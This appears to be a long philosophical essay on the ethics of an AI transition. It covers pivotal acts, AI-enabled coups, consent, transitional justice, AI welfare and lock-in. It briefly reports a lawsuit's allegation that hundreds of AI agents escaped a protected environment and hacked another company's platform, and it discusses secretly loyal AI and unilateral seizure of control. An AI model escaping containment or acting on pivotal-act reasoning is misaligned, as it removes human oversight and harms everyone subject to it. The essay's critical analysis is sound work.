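Some people who expect an AI catastrophe think one group may have to prevent it without asking anyone, through a single drastic step they call a pivotal act. The AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out their argument in order to reject it, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). They argue that an AI with human-level general abilities could kill everyone unless its makers align it very carefully. If the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AI. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to shut down all the other projects, by force if necessary.

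In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no mild act would be enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. His example of an act that would be enough is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says that persuading the public with well-argued posts would not stop a careless company six months later, and that an AI powerful enough to stop that company would not be weak enough for its weakness to make it safe.

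Critch accepts both premises but not the conclusion, because a group with a powerful AI does not have to act alone. It can show neutral, influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they can help regulate everyone. Critch also argues that even planning a pivotal act does harm. A company that intends to sabotage its rivals must hire people willing to do it, and such people tend to distrust their partners and one another. Rivals hear of the plan when staff change jobs, fear for their own safety and race harder. Once the company has the means, it will feel pressure to use them before anyone can stop it. Critch agrees that humanity should have emergency tools for shutting down runaway AI, but does not want AI companies planning to build them.

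A sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes a way for many institutions to achieve the same result in stages. Governments and companies might each build part of an "AI immune system" that makes the internet more secure and can disable hardware running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. The objection is fair, and even if ten governments shared the decision, the people of the other 180 or so countries would not have been asked. Critch claims only that the shared process is safer and more practical to attempt, not that it will succeed.

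The case for acting alone depends heavily on what would happen if the group held back. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if nobody intervenes, 10% if one company acts alone and 12% if governments act together. The company may claim to remove 20 percentage points of risk, but that is only 2 more than governments would remove together. Even 2 points would mean 160 million lives in expectation, so an evaluator who cares about process can't dismiss them. But if governments could reduce the risk only to 25%, acting alone would be 15 points better, and the case for it would be much stronger.

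The company would also have to trust its own estimates. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg point out that when several well-meaning groups can each act alone, the decision falls to whichever is most optimistic about acting. If five companies each had a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a pivotal act was necessary, the chance that at least one attempted it would be 41%. Requiring several to agree would remove most of that risk, but it could also block an act that was necessary.

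A group that could carry out a pivotal act could probably also take power for selfish reasons. Past coups needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could do these people's work, making their cooperation unnecessary. The main dangers it identifies are AI systems that are loyal to a few leaders, sometimes secretly, and leaders who have sole access to the most capable systems. Independent audits and wider access would reduce both dangers. Rulers who need nobody's cooperation also have little reason to step down, and Bostrom and colleagues expect automated surveillance to help a regime survive without support from the public or other elites.

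### What would a fair process require?

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the weight that people with different values give to various policies, rather than defending one theory of justice. Most people, for instance, would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Since nobody knows who will end up with power, most people have reason to want it spread widely and to agree in advance to share the wealth. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year.

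Bostrom and colleagues require the decision process itself to show wisdom and technical understanding, act quickly, and adapt rules to new circumstances. A government that can't act quickly could instead slow AI development until its procedures can keep up. A competent dictatorship could meet all these requirements. Bostrom and colleagues do discuss consent, accountability and political participation, but as principles that people may need to rethink, strengthen or abandon. They also want some actor to be able to impose drastic measures, such as intensive global surveillance, if the alternative is catastrophe. This puts them closer to the defenders of pivotal acts than to Critch.

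AI could make meaningful consent harder to obtain. An AI might be so persuasive that it could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, and their agreement would then mean very little. People might need an AI adviser of their own before their agreement counted, much as the law gives children extra protection. Elections have a similar weakness if digital minds can vote and copy themselves, because whoever could afford the most copies would win. A society would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or accept that wealth would decide elections.

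AI could also weaken the practical case for voting. Elections give governments information and make them consider many people's interests, and a superintelligence might do both better by studying what people want. But if participation matters in itself, accurately predicting someone's vote doesn't replace letting them vote. Similarly, the woman with the bank account could object to a stranger deciding how to spend her money, even if the stranger always guessed correctly what she would choose.

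### What do people want?

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation.

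These answers are evidence against the idea that Americans have tacitly approved the current pace. They don't show what people would choose if a slower pace meant waiting longer for a cancer drug, and they cover only one country. It is also unclear whom Americans would trust to decide. When they were asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither could do a good job, more than chose either party.

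According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tens of thousands of people signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The letter therefore made public agreement a condition in addition to safety, but it doesn't specify how large a majority is needed or which public must agree. A ban would also need enforcement, and the same paper acknowledges that its proposed treaty carries some risk of authoritarianism, though less than the current course.

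On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a state law on business practices, not on a right to be consulted. The plaintiffs allege that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also quote the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, though that need not mean extinction. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, the companies can't guarantee the kind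 of compensation that would make air travel acceptable on the ex post view.

A court order would be another decision that most people had no part in. It would still have a better claim to authority than a company's decision, because the judge would apply a law that elected representatives passed, and the companies could appeal.

Psychologists have tested whether people accept bad outcomes more readily when the procedure is fair. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment before an experimenter set their goals for a task, and let others comment only afterwards, when their comments could change nothing. Both groups rated the procedure fairer than did students who had no chance to comment, and those who commented beforehand rated it fairest. The economists Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels similarly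 report in *Fair Procedures* (2005) that players accepted an unequal split of money more readily when it came from an unbiased lottery.

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, 2019) found across many experiments that fair procedures made people more willing to accept decisions, but that whether they liked the outcome mattered far more. A government that consults people about AI therefore shouldn't expect workers who lose their jobs to be content. The students who commented too late also show that people can feel fairly treated without having had any influence. A ruler could therefore stage a consultation simply to keep the public quiet, and the public's acceptance wouldn't show that the ruler had the right to decide.

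### Nobody agreed to the present either

People didn't consent to ageing, cancer or the nuclear weapons that already threaten them. If imposing a risk without consent is wrong, a government that holds back a cure also seems to do wrong, since the patients who die waiting did not agree to wait. If everyone had a veto, people could block both the launch of an AI system and its delay, yet one of the two has to happen. This is a strong argument against individual vetoes, but it doesn't follow that a company may choose for everyone. When people disagree and must share one outcome, it is even more important to have a procedure that gives each of them a say.

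Such procedures take time. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths and was otherwise ready to launch, waiting three months for a referendum campaign would mean nearly eight million preventable deaths. The campaign would add no deaths if safety researchers needed those three months anyway, which will often be the case, judging by the timing models. Those who favour delay still have to justify it to the people who would die during it. Rethink Priorities describes a similar test for donors, who must imagine explaining to a desperately poor person why they moved money from preventing malaria to reducing existential risk. An evaluator who cares about process can value consultation without thinking it worth any number of lives.

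People who aren't born yet can't vote, and they may far outnumber the living. Contractualists can partly allow for them, because Scanlon's test covers the reasons of anyone in a given position, whether or not that person can speak today. Governments can also appoint someone to represent later generations, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner. But neither approach lets future people speak for themselves. This limits what a majority may do now and gives it a reason to leave its successors able to change course. It doesn't strengthen a small group's claim to rule. A couple who emigrate can't consult the children they haven't had yet, but that doesn't give their neighbour the right to decide where they live.

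### One wrong to prevent many

If seizing power is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid one seizure that would prevent five. Suppose five groups are about to attempt coups with AI, and a sixth can stop them only by seizing power first. Someone who accepts Nozick's side constraints would tell the sixth group to refrain, and would then have to explain why respecting rights should lead to more violations of them.

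The usual explanation is that a right protects a person from being used, and would protect nobody if others could set it aside whenever doing so would benefit more people. Many people find this convincing when the choice is between killing one innocent person and letting five die, but much less convincing when the alternative is the end of humanity. Some philosophers therefore hold that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. They then have to say how much is enough, and the sixth group will be tempted to set that level low.

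The example is also less of a dilemma than it looks. The five groups have no right to carry out their coups, so disabling their systems does not wrong them. The sixth group would wrong everyone else it then rules. It would wrong them far less if it stopped the coups and handed control to an elected legislature within a week than if it stayed in power for forty years, and stopping the coups cannot by itself justify the extra time.

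## Can wrongs done on the way be put right afterwards?

When rulers who seized power give it up, their country has to decide what to do about them and about the people they wronged. Many countries have faced this decision after dictatorships and civil wars, and their responses are called transitional justice. The United Nations' *The rule of law and transitional justice in conflict and post-conflict societies* (2004) defines it as all the ways a society tries to "come to terms with a legacy of large-scale past abuses", so as to hold people accountable, serve justice and achieve reconciliation.

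Trials punish those responsible. A truth commission is a temporary official body that investigates a whole period, usually by hearing thousands of witnesses, and publishes its findings. It can seldom punish anyone. Reparations can include money, returned land, medical care or an official apology. Institutional reform includes removing police officers and judges who took part in abuses. Governments also often grant an amnesty, a legal promise not to prosecute. The United Nations refuses to endorse amnesties for genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

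The legal scholar Teitel (2003), in *Transitional Justice Genealogy*, finds that the kind of justice countries pursue has closely followed what their politics allowed. The Allies could try Germany's leaders at Nuremberg after 1945 because Germany had surrendered completely. When dictatorships fell in Latin America and eastern Europe in the 1980s and 1990s, the outgoing rulers often still had supporters in the army or the civil service, and many new governments settled for truth commissions and amnesties. Transitional justice had become routine by the end of the century, and a permanent International Criminal Court soon followed. Teitel thought the main aim of transitional justice by then was to keep the peace through a minimal rule of law.

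### Peace at the victims' expense

A general who expects life in prison has a strong reason to keep fighting or stay in office. An amnesty removes that reason and may save thousands of lives. But a woman whose son the general's men tortured to death can object that the country made peace by giving up her claim without asking her.

The threat that leads a government to grant an amnesty may be real but temporary. Argentina convicted leaders of its former military government in 1985. Soldiers then mutinied, and by 1987 Congress had passed laws that stopped most further trials. In 2005, when the army was no longer a danger, the Supreme Court struck those laws down, and courts have since convicted more than a thousand people. The amnesty delayed justice for some of the victims' families by about twenty years, and other relatives died before it came.

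### South Africa's exchange of amnesty for truth

In the early 1990s South Africa's government and the African National Congress negotiated an end to apartheid, the system of white rule and racial segregation. The security forces were still intact, and many of their members had tortured or killed opponents of the government. The interim constitution of 1993 therefore promised an amnesty, but Parliament later attached conditions. Each applicant had to tell the Truth and Reconciliation Commission everything about the crime and show that it had a political aim, but did not have to apologise. Once the commission granted amnesty, nobody could prosecute the applicant or sue for damages.

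Dirk Coetzee, who had commanded a police death squad, received amnesty in 1997 for the murder of the lawyer Griffiths Mxenge, although the family objected. The Mxenges and other families had already asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the amnesty law. The court refused in 1996, reasoning that without an amnesty, wrongdoers would have little incentive to tell the truth and the settlement might never have happened.

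By November 2000 the commission had received 7,112 applications for amnesty. It had granted 849, about 12%, and refused 5,392. Later counts put the grants at nearly 1,200. Most of those refused were prisoners whose crimes had no political aim, and few generals or politicians applied at all. The commission recommended paying each victim between about 100,000 and 140,000 rand over six years, but the government gave each a single payment of 30,000 rand.

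The exchange gave people a reason to confess only if they risked prosecution by staying silent, and that risk turned out to be fairly low. The commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, but few reached a court. In 1999 it refused amnesty to six policemen over the killing of four activists known as the Cradock Four. None of the six stood trial, and all have since died. Lukhanyo Calata, the son of one of the four, has given evidence that John Jeffery, then deputy justice minister, said in 2017 that the lack of prosecutions was part of a negotiated settlement. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that Jeffery denies this. Sokutu's *THE NPA SHOULD TAKE FULL RESPONSIBILITY FOR FAILING TRC VICTIMS AND FAMILIES* (2026) reports that the former president Thabo Mbeki also denies political interference and blames the prosecutors. An official inquiry under the retired judge Sisi Khampepe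 is trying to establish what happened. SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026) gives its new deadline as 31 May 2027, some three decades after the truth commission's first hearings.

South Africa has held free elections since 1994, so someone who judges the exchange only by whether democracy lasted can call it a success. Calata's complaint is that the state promised to prosecute those who didn't earn amnesty and then failed to do so. That complaint would still be valid even if the failure had done democracy no harm.

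### Colombia's special court

Colombia offered a less generous bargain to the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army that had fought the state since 1964. Voters narrowly rejected the first peace agreement in a referendum in October 2016. The government revised it and had Congress approve the new version without a second referendum, and some opponents still criticize the government for that.

The agreement allows amnesty for rebellion but not for war crimes or crimes against humanity. Those crimes go to a special court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP). People who promptly admit full responsibility spend five to eight years under restrictions on their movement, doing work that repairs some of the damage. Those who confess late can get up to eight years in prison, and those who deny responsibility and are convicted can get up to twenty.

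In September 2025 the court sentenced seven former FARC leaders in a case covering more than 21,000 kidnappings. That month it also sentenced former soldiers of one battalion for 135 killings. Victims, defendants and state bodies filed 31 appeals. El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026) reports that the appeal judges upheld both convictions in July 2026, with some changes to the FARC sentence. The FARC leaders began serving their sentences in September 2026, nine years after the court's creation, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué la JEP se tomó 9 años para sancionar a “Timochenko* (2026). Their work includes transcribing victims' testimony, which is done by Rodrigo Londoño, the FARC's last commander, while another leader supervises the building of schools and a third looks for the remains of missing people (García, 2026, *El aniversario del Proceso de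 Paz cogió a los comandantes*). Mesa Loaiza (2026), in *La prueba de fuego de la JEP*, reports that victims are divided over letting FARC leaders take part in that search.

In October 2026 the court charged ten former FARC commanders with crimes against five Indigenous peoples, as 14ymedio's *Condenan a altos mandos de las FARC por crímenes contra pueblos indígenas* (2026) reports. In November it sentenced five former soldiers for 35 "false positive" killings, in which troops murdered civilians and passed them off as guerrillas. These sentences, too, involve no prison, according to The Rio Times' *Colombia Peace Court Sentences 5 Ex-Soldiers* (2026).

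By results alone, the settlement has a mixed record. In June the United Nations (2026) reported that more than 11,000 fighters had laid down their arms and that Colombia was more peaceful overall than in the worst years of the war. But attackers have killed 493 of those former fighters, about 4%, and other armed groups still fight over territory and illegal mining. Victims have registered 14.2 million hectares of land as stolen, and courts have ordered the return of only 1.1 million. Nobody knows how much of the remaining violence would have happened without the settlement.

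The bargain may end before the sentences do. In October 2026 two right-wing parties won a first Senate vote on a constitutional amendment to close the court in 2028 (Semana, *La JEP se cerraría en 2028*, 2026). By mid-November the amendment had little time left to get through Congress (El Espectador, *¿Cómo va el proyecto que pretende limitar la JEP en 2028?*, 2026). Outside supervision has also weakened, because the United Nations stopped checking in October 2025 whether offenders carry out their sentences (United Nations, 2026). The fighters gave up their weapons at the start, but the victims were to receive truth and reparation over many years, so the victims depend far more on later governments keeping the promise.

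### Murphy's two requirements

Suppose two countries are equally peaceful and democratic thirty years after a civil war. One held trials, searched for the missing and paid the victims, while the other banned all discussion of the war. Someone who asks only whether peace and democracy lasted must rank them equally.

The philosopher Murphy rejects that verdict in *The Conceptual Foundations of Transitional Justice*. For Murphy, transitional justice is the just pursuit of a transformed society. A country must change how citizens and officials deal with one another, so that officials obey the law, people have reason to trust their institutions, and no group is shut out of political and economic life. It must also respond fittingly to victims and wrongdoers while making these changes. Murphy compares this to the ethics of war, in which a good cause doesn't excuse an army that fights unjustly.

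Murphy argues that ordinary theories of punishment and compensation don't fit these cases well because they assume a reasonably just society in which crime is the exception. In such a society, a court can imprison a burglar and return the stolen goods, and life goes back to normal. Under apartheid, the police and the law were themselves part of the wrong, so there was no acceptable normal state to go back to. That is why offering wrongdoers amnesty in exchange for the truth might be a fitting response in South Africa, even though it would be outrageous in Norway.

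After Franco's dictatorship, Spain largely met Murphy's first demand but left the second unmet for decades. An amnesty law of 1977 protected the dictatorship's officials, and the main parties agreed to leave the past alone. Spain has been a democracy ever since, but more than 100,000 of the people killed in the civil war and under Franco were left in unmarked graves, and many of their children died without finding them.

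The theory is less helpful when the two demands conflict. Most people would probably let one general go free if a trial carried a 20% risk of a new civil war, but probably not if the risk were 0.1%. Murphy's theory explains why something of value is lost either way, but it doesn't show how to weigh one loss against the other. According to a review quoted by the University of Illinois, Murphy accepts that such dilemmas exist and still thinks we can judge some responses more just than others.

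### Do trials, amnesties and truth commissions work?

The dilemma is serious only to the extent that pursuing justice endangers peace, and researchers disagree about how much it does. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (2010), by Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink, covers 100 countries. Those that prosecuted officials after a transition later had less torture and killing by the state, and prosecutions in neighbouring countries seemed to reduce these abuses too.

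Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter studied about ninety transitions to democracy since 1970 in *The Justice Balance* (2010). They found that neither trials nor amnesties alone made a clear difference to human rights, and that countries that used only a truth commission did worse. Human rights improved most where countries combined trials with amnesties, with or without a truth commission. Argentina used both, though years apart. Olsen and colleagues suggest that amnesties keep a new democracy stable while trials show that officials must answer for what they do.

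In *Trials and Errors* (2003), Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri looked at 32 civil wars and concluded that trials had done little to prevent further atrocities, and that an amnesty often did more when a government was strong enough to enforce it.

The studies disagree partly because they sample different countries, and an angry general is much more dangerous in the middle of a civil war than in a country where the generals have already given up power. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that can put its former rulers on trial probably has a weak army and sound courts, so its human rights record might have improved without the trials. *State-Level Effects of Transitional Justice* (2010), a review of the research by Oskar Thoms, James Ron and Roland Paris, found too little reliable evidence to support strong claims in either direction.

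A government that claims justice for victims would wreck the peace would therefore have to show that the danger is real in its own case. Supporters of trials can't promise that trials will prevent later abuses, but they can still argue that victims are owed trials.

### Who might have a claim after an AI transition?

Teitel's and Murphy's works deal with war and political repression, so applying them to AI is an analogy. The analogy is closest for the seized route, on which a small group takes power, governs well for forty years and then steps down. Nobody has lost income, so there is nothing for a payment to replace. But the United Nations' principles on reparation also include public acknowledgement, apology and guarantees that the wrong won't happen again. The group could publish its records and face a court, and the new government could make another seizure much harder. These steps would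 be better than silence, though still worse than never having seized power. An apology would count for less if the group had planned it from the start, since someone who plans to wrong people and apologise afterwards has already decided that their objections don't matter.

The analogy with transitional justice fits people who lose their livelihoods less well, because transitional justice has mostly dealt with killing, torture and imprisonment. South Africa's commission looked closely at about 20,000 victims of such crimes but not at the roughly 3.5 million people the government had forced from their homes. The legal scholar Sharp (2013) cites the suggestion that the field might look quite different if the transitions of the 1980s and 1990s had aimed at socialism instead of Western-style democracy. People's goals for a transition thus affect which losses they treat as wrongs. If the goal of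 an AI transition is growth, people may see lost livelihoods as a normal part of it.

Ordinary law already handles some claims about work that AI companies took. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training AI on books the company had bought was lawful, so the settlement did not cover competition from the AI. A translator who loses clients to a chatbot has no similar case.

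Nuclear testing offers a precedent for compensating people exposed to danger. Under a 1990 law, the United States paid $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of its tests in Nevada and later developed certain cancers, without requiring proof that radiation had caused the illness. A similar rule could help graduates who can't show that they lost out on a job because of AI, by paying everyone who entered the most affected occupations in certain years. In the Marshall Islands, where the United States also tested bombs, a tribunal awarded more than $2 billion, but its fund had started with $150 million and ran out. Neither scheme paid people merely for having been at risk. The share of AI's benefits that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn propose would reach people who were only put at risk, but as a fair division of gains and not as reparation for a wrong.

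If AI systems can be harmed, they might have claims to repair. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest that developers may owe AI systems compensation for restrictions that safety required, and could store early systems so that a safer society can compensate those systems later. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, giving the models' possible welfare as one of its reasons.

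AI systems that were wronged and then stored could be started again, unlike human victims who have died. It is unclear what they would be owed. If a company ran a million copies of a system at once and kept one file, restarting that file might benefit the victims, or it might create a new individual who had never suffered anything.

### When nobody can put it right

Past settlements happened because each side needed something from the other. Colombia's government wanted the FARC's weapons, and the FARC wanted to leave the jungle without serving long prison terms. Rulers whose AI systems do the work of soldiers and police might need nothing from the public. If their rule became locked in, they would also appoint the judges. Argentina's courts reopened their cases against military officers because the army had lost its power while many of those officers were still alive. Neither condition may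 ever hold under rulers who control the most capable AI and perhaps a cure for ageing.

A promise of amnesty might persuade rulers who have seized power to leave, but it could also encourage others to seize it. Suppose such rulers have a 10% chance of stepping down if they expect prosecution and a 40% chance if they expect an amnesty. Once they are in power, the amnesty looks well worth offering. But if everyone knows in advance that usurpers go free, the chance of a seizure might rise from 1% to 2%. The chance of a seizure that never ends would then be 60% of 2%, or 1.2%, compared with 90% of 1%, or 0.9%, if prosecution were certain. A country would do better to commit to prosecution beforehand, although it would be tempted to break that commitment after a seizure.

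People exposed to a risk of extinction may be owed a lower risk, a share of the wealth or a say in the decision. Whatever they are owed has to reach them before the outcome is known, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate and nobody to do the compensating.

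## Can the destination be known well enough to judge by it?

Anyone who asks people to accept hardship or danger for a better world needs some idea of what that world would be like. Hardly anyone has such an idea of the world after superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill admitted that even as a moral philosopher he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays for Forethought advise us to act as if we knew almost nothing about the best futures we could achieve.

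This ignorance seems to favour judging a transition by its path. A planner who judges by the endpoint would have to know which lasting state is best, whether people can reach it and which steps lead there. Hardship and coercion along the way are much easier to see. If two plans are both meant to produce a splendid world in 2200 and nobody can check whether either would, it seems sensible to choose the one under which people are treated better in 2030.

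However, people who can't describe the best future can still recognise some of the worst, such as extinction or permanent tyranny, and an evaluator who looks only at endpoints can try to avoid those. Distant effects also cancel out only if ignorance about them is nearly complete. Suppose a plan reduces welfare now by 100 units and will make the long-run future either a million units better or a million units worse. If both results are equally likely, they cancel out, leaving only the present loss. But if the chance of improvement is 50.1%, the expected long-run gain is 2,000 units, twenty times the present loss.

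### Popper and Berlin on utopian plans

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted two ways of changing a society. Utopian engineering starts from a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match it. Piecemeal engineering changes one institution at a time to remove the most urgent evils, for example by introducing unemployment insurance. If a piecemeal reform fails, the damage is limited, and people can usually tell what went wrong because little else has changed, whereas a government that changes many things at once can't tell which of them caused a food shortage.

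Popper also thought that utopian planners lose the means of discovering their mistakes. Rebuilding a society requires a powerful central government that overrides many complaints, and people who fear punishment stop complaining, so even well-meaning rulers don't hear about the harm they do. The rebuilding may also outlast these rulers, and if their successors prefer a different ideal, the earlier sacrifices may have been for nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper wanted citizens and institutions to bring the critical spirit of natural science to politics. Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, describes this as boldness in theory combined with caution in action.

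Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas who admired Herzen, gave a related warning in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988). He argued that people who believe one last effort will make humanity happy for ever will accept any sacrifice for it, even though only the sacrifice is certain. Leaders who say that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs go on breaking them, and "the habit of breaking them grows, but the omelette remains invisible". Berlin also doubted that a perfect society is possible even in theory, because real goods such as liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, conflict. If he is right, there is no single best destination for further research to find.

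An uncertain benefit can justify harm that is certain, as when a patient has chemotherapy that may not cure them. Berlin's warning is most persuasive when the promised benefit is so large that its defenders no longer ask how likely it is, and when other people bear the harm. Popper's method is also limited, because it works only if people survive their mistakes and can correct them. Companies can release AI systems in small steps and learn from each one, but no one could correct the mistake of building a superintelligence that killed everyone.

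### A place to stop on the way

MacAskill proposes another kind of target in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know which career to choose can still see that a good education will help. Similarly, people might recognise a society well placed to find a good future before they know what that future is.

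Utopians choose a final state and aim for it. MacAskill thinks this approach has a terrible record, since most past utopias now look repellent. Others, following Popper, solve urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill objects that a transition to superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, so people need a way to decide which matter most. Someone who looks only for the next problem to solve might speed up AI to cure diseases without asking whether society is wise enough to handle what follows.

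Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests a similar list for whole societies: wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time and be stable enough to last. MacAskill and Ord have promoted one version, the "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe and works out what kind of future would be best. With AI doing much of the thinking, it might not take long. Another possible version is Nozick's "meta-utopia", where many communities try out different ways of life and anyone may leave.

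MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This definition includes a society with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of extinction, even though the list of goods includes a very low risk of catastrophe. It excludes a peaceful society certain to stay forever at 30% of the best outcome's value.

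That makes viatopia look like an endpoint standard applied earlier, because what counts is where the society is likely to go next. But MacAskill defines an outcome as the whole history of a society. Someone who thinks a dictator's seizure of power spoils everything built on it can therefore deny that any society reached that way is a viatopia. For someone who adds up welfare, this definition changes almost nothing, because the hardship on the rushed route is far too small a part of a million-year total to move a society across a threshold of one half. So viatopia is a path standard only for people who already give great weight to process.

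### Replies to viatopia

In the online discussion, David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. The comparison with a teenager partly answers this, since people with very different aims can agree that war and ignorance are obstacles. But they may disagree about the rest of the list. For example, a constitution that is hard to overturn protects the conditions for reflection, but it also closes off futures that later generations might prefer. Mathers also noted that the essay doesn't mention concentrated wealth or power, although MacAskill discusses the danger at length elsewhere.

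Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that better arguments would win, because people disagree about which arguments are better and most lack the ability or training to examine their values well. AI might make this worse. Dai thought a solution would require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. Tristan Katz objected that describing a good future after superintelligence could encourage people to build it when they should delay.

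A commenter named Simon suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, might lead to a good future without anyone having to design it. Ord replied that a market can be efficient, in the sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing, while billions of people remain poor. Simon agreed that redistribution would be needed too. Charbel Raphael would combine the approaches, with local experiments in different ways of living, a budget for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared ideal.

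Societies may also be too impatient for a long reflection. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests starting with a one-month pause in advanced AI development, or a one-month global convention to write a constitution. People could use the month to decide whether they need more time. The convention could also adopt a one-year constitution, after which its members would renegotiate. Jacob Watts pointed out that a series of temporary constitutions, each longer than the last, could also be a gradual lock-in. That would depend on whether people could really refuse the next extension.

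### How could early choices last?

Many people expect the effects of present choices to wash out over centuries, as most have in the past. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that AI could change this. A period of unpredictable change can still end in a settled outcome. Lock-in, in this sense, happens when an event greatly narrows the range of possible long-run outcomes, even if society keeps changing afterward.

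New technology could give the people in charge much more control over what comes after them. They could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of police and military robots, and store copies in several places. If later versions changed as they learned, the government could restart the original to check them, as if American judges could ask James Madison what the Constitution meant. A ruler might live indefinitely or fill the government with digital copies of himself. Societies could also design their successors' preferences. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens who had been made to approve of the regime, and even a democracy could entrench today's moral mistakes by making sure its children shared them. People might alter their own minds, perhaps to make their religious faith unshakeable.

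The things that usually upset rulers' plans could become rarer. Once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, no new invention would disrupt the existing order. Better forecasting would prevent many disasters and political blunders. A single dominant power would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, rival powers might each keep what they hold if defence became much easier than attack. The first groups to settle other star systems might then own them for good.

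None of this has to work perfectly from the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come before anyone had the means to rule for ever.

MacAskill expects this soon for several reasons. When the essay appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 77% chance of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by 2045. That forecast came more than a year before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at twice the earlier pace. If progress became explosive, a country with a small lead could quickly become dominant. Its leaders could justify emergency powers by pointing to real dangers such as engineered diseases, and longer lives would give them more reason to keep those powers.

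MacAskill expects our uncertainty about the value of the future, measured by its variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. By this personal estimate, about two-thirds will remain in 2100. The mechanisms could make a choice last, but rulers may not agree for long enough to use them, and an AI enforcing an old constitution may not interpret it as its founders intended. Still, the possibility of a lasting choice is serious enough to weaken the claim that whatever happens during the transition will soon be forgotten.

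### Would different routes converge?

If every route eventually led to the same good world, people who cared only about the endpoint would have little reason to worry about who ran the transition. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with some readers of their drafts, who thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and do it.

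People agree that health and wealth are good partly because both help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure and someone who values achievement may want very different worlds. Moral views have also improved in many countries over the past few centuries, but we judge this by modern values, which those centuries produced. And some victims can't campaign for change as slaves and women did. Chickens can't protest their treatment, and people could design digital minds never to complain.

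Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, but people might ask them only how to get more of what they already want. Great wealth could make generosity cheap, but billionaires now hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, only 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Patient altruists might come to own more of the world because they save more, but they may not have time if the important decisions come early, and patient people don't necessarily have good values.

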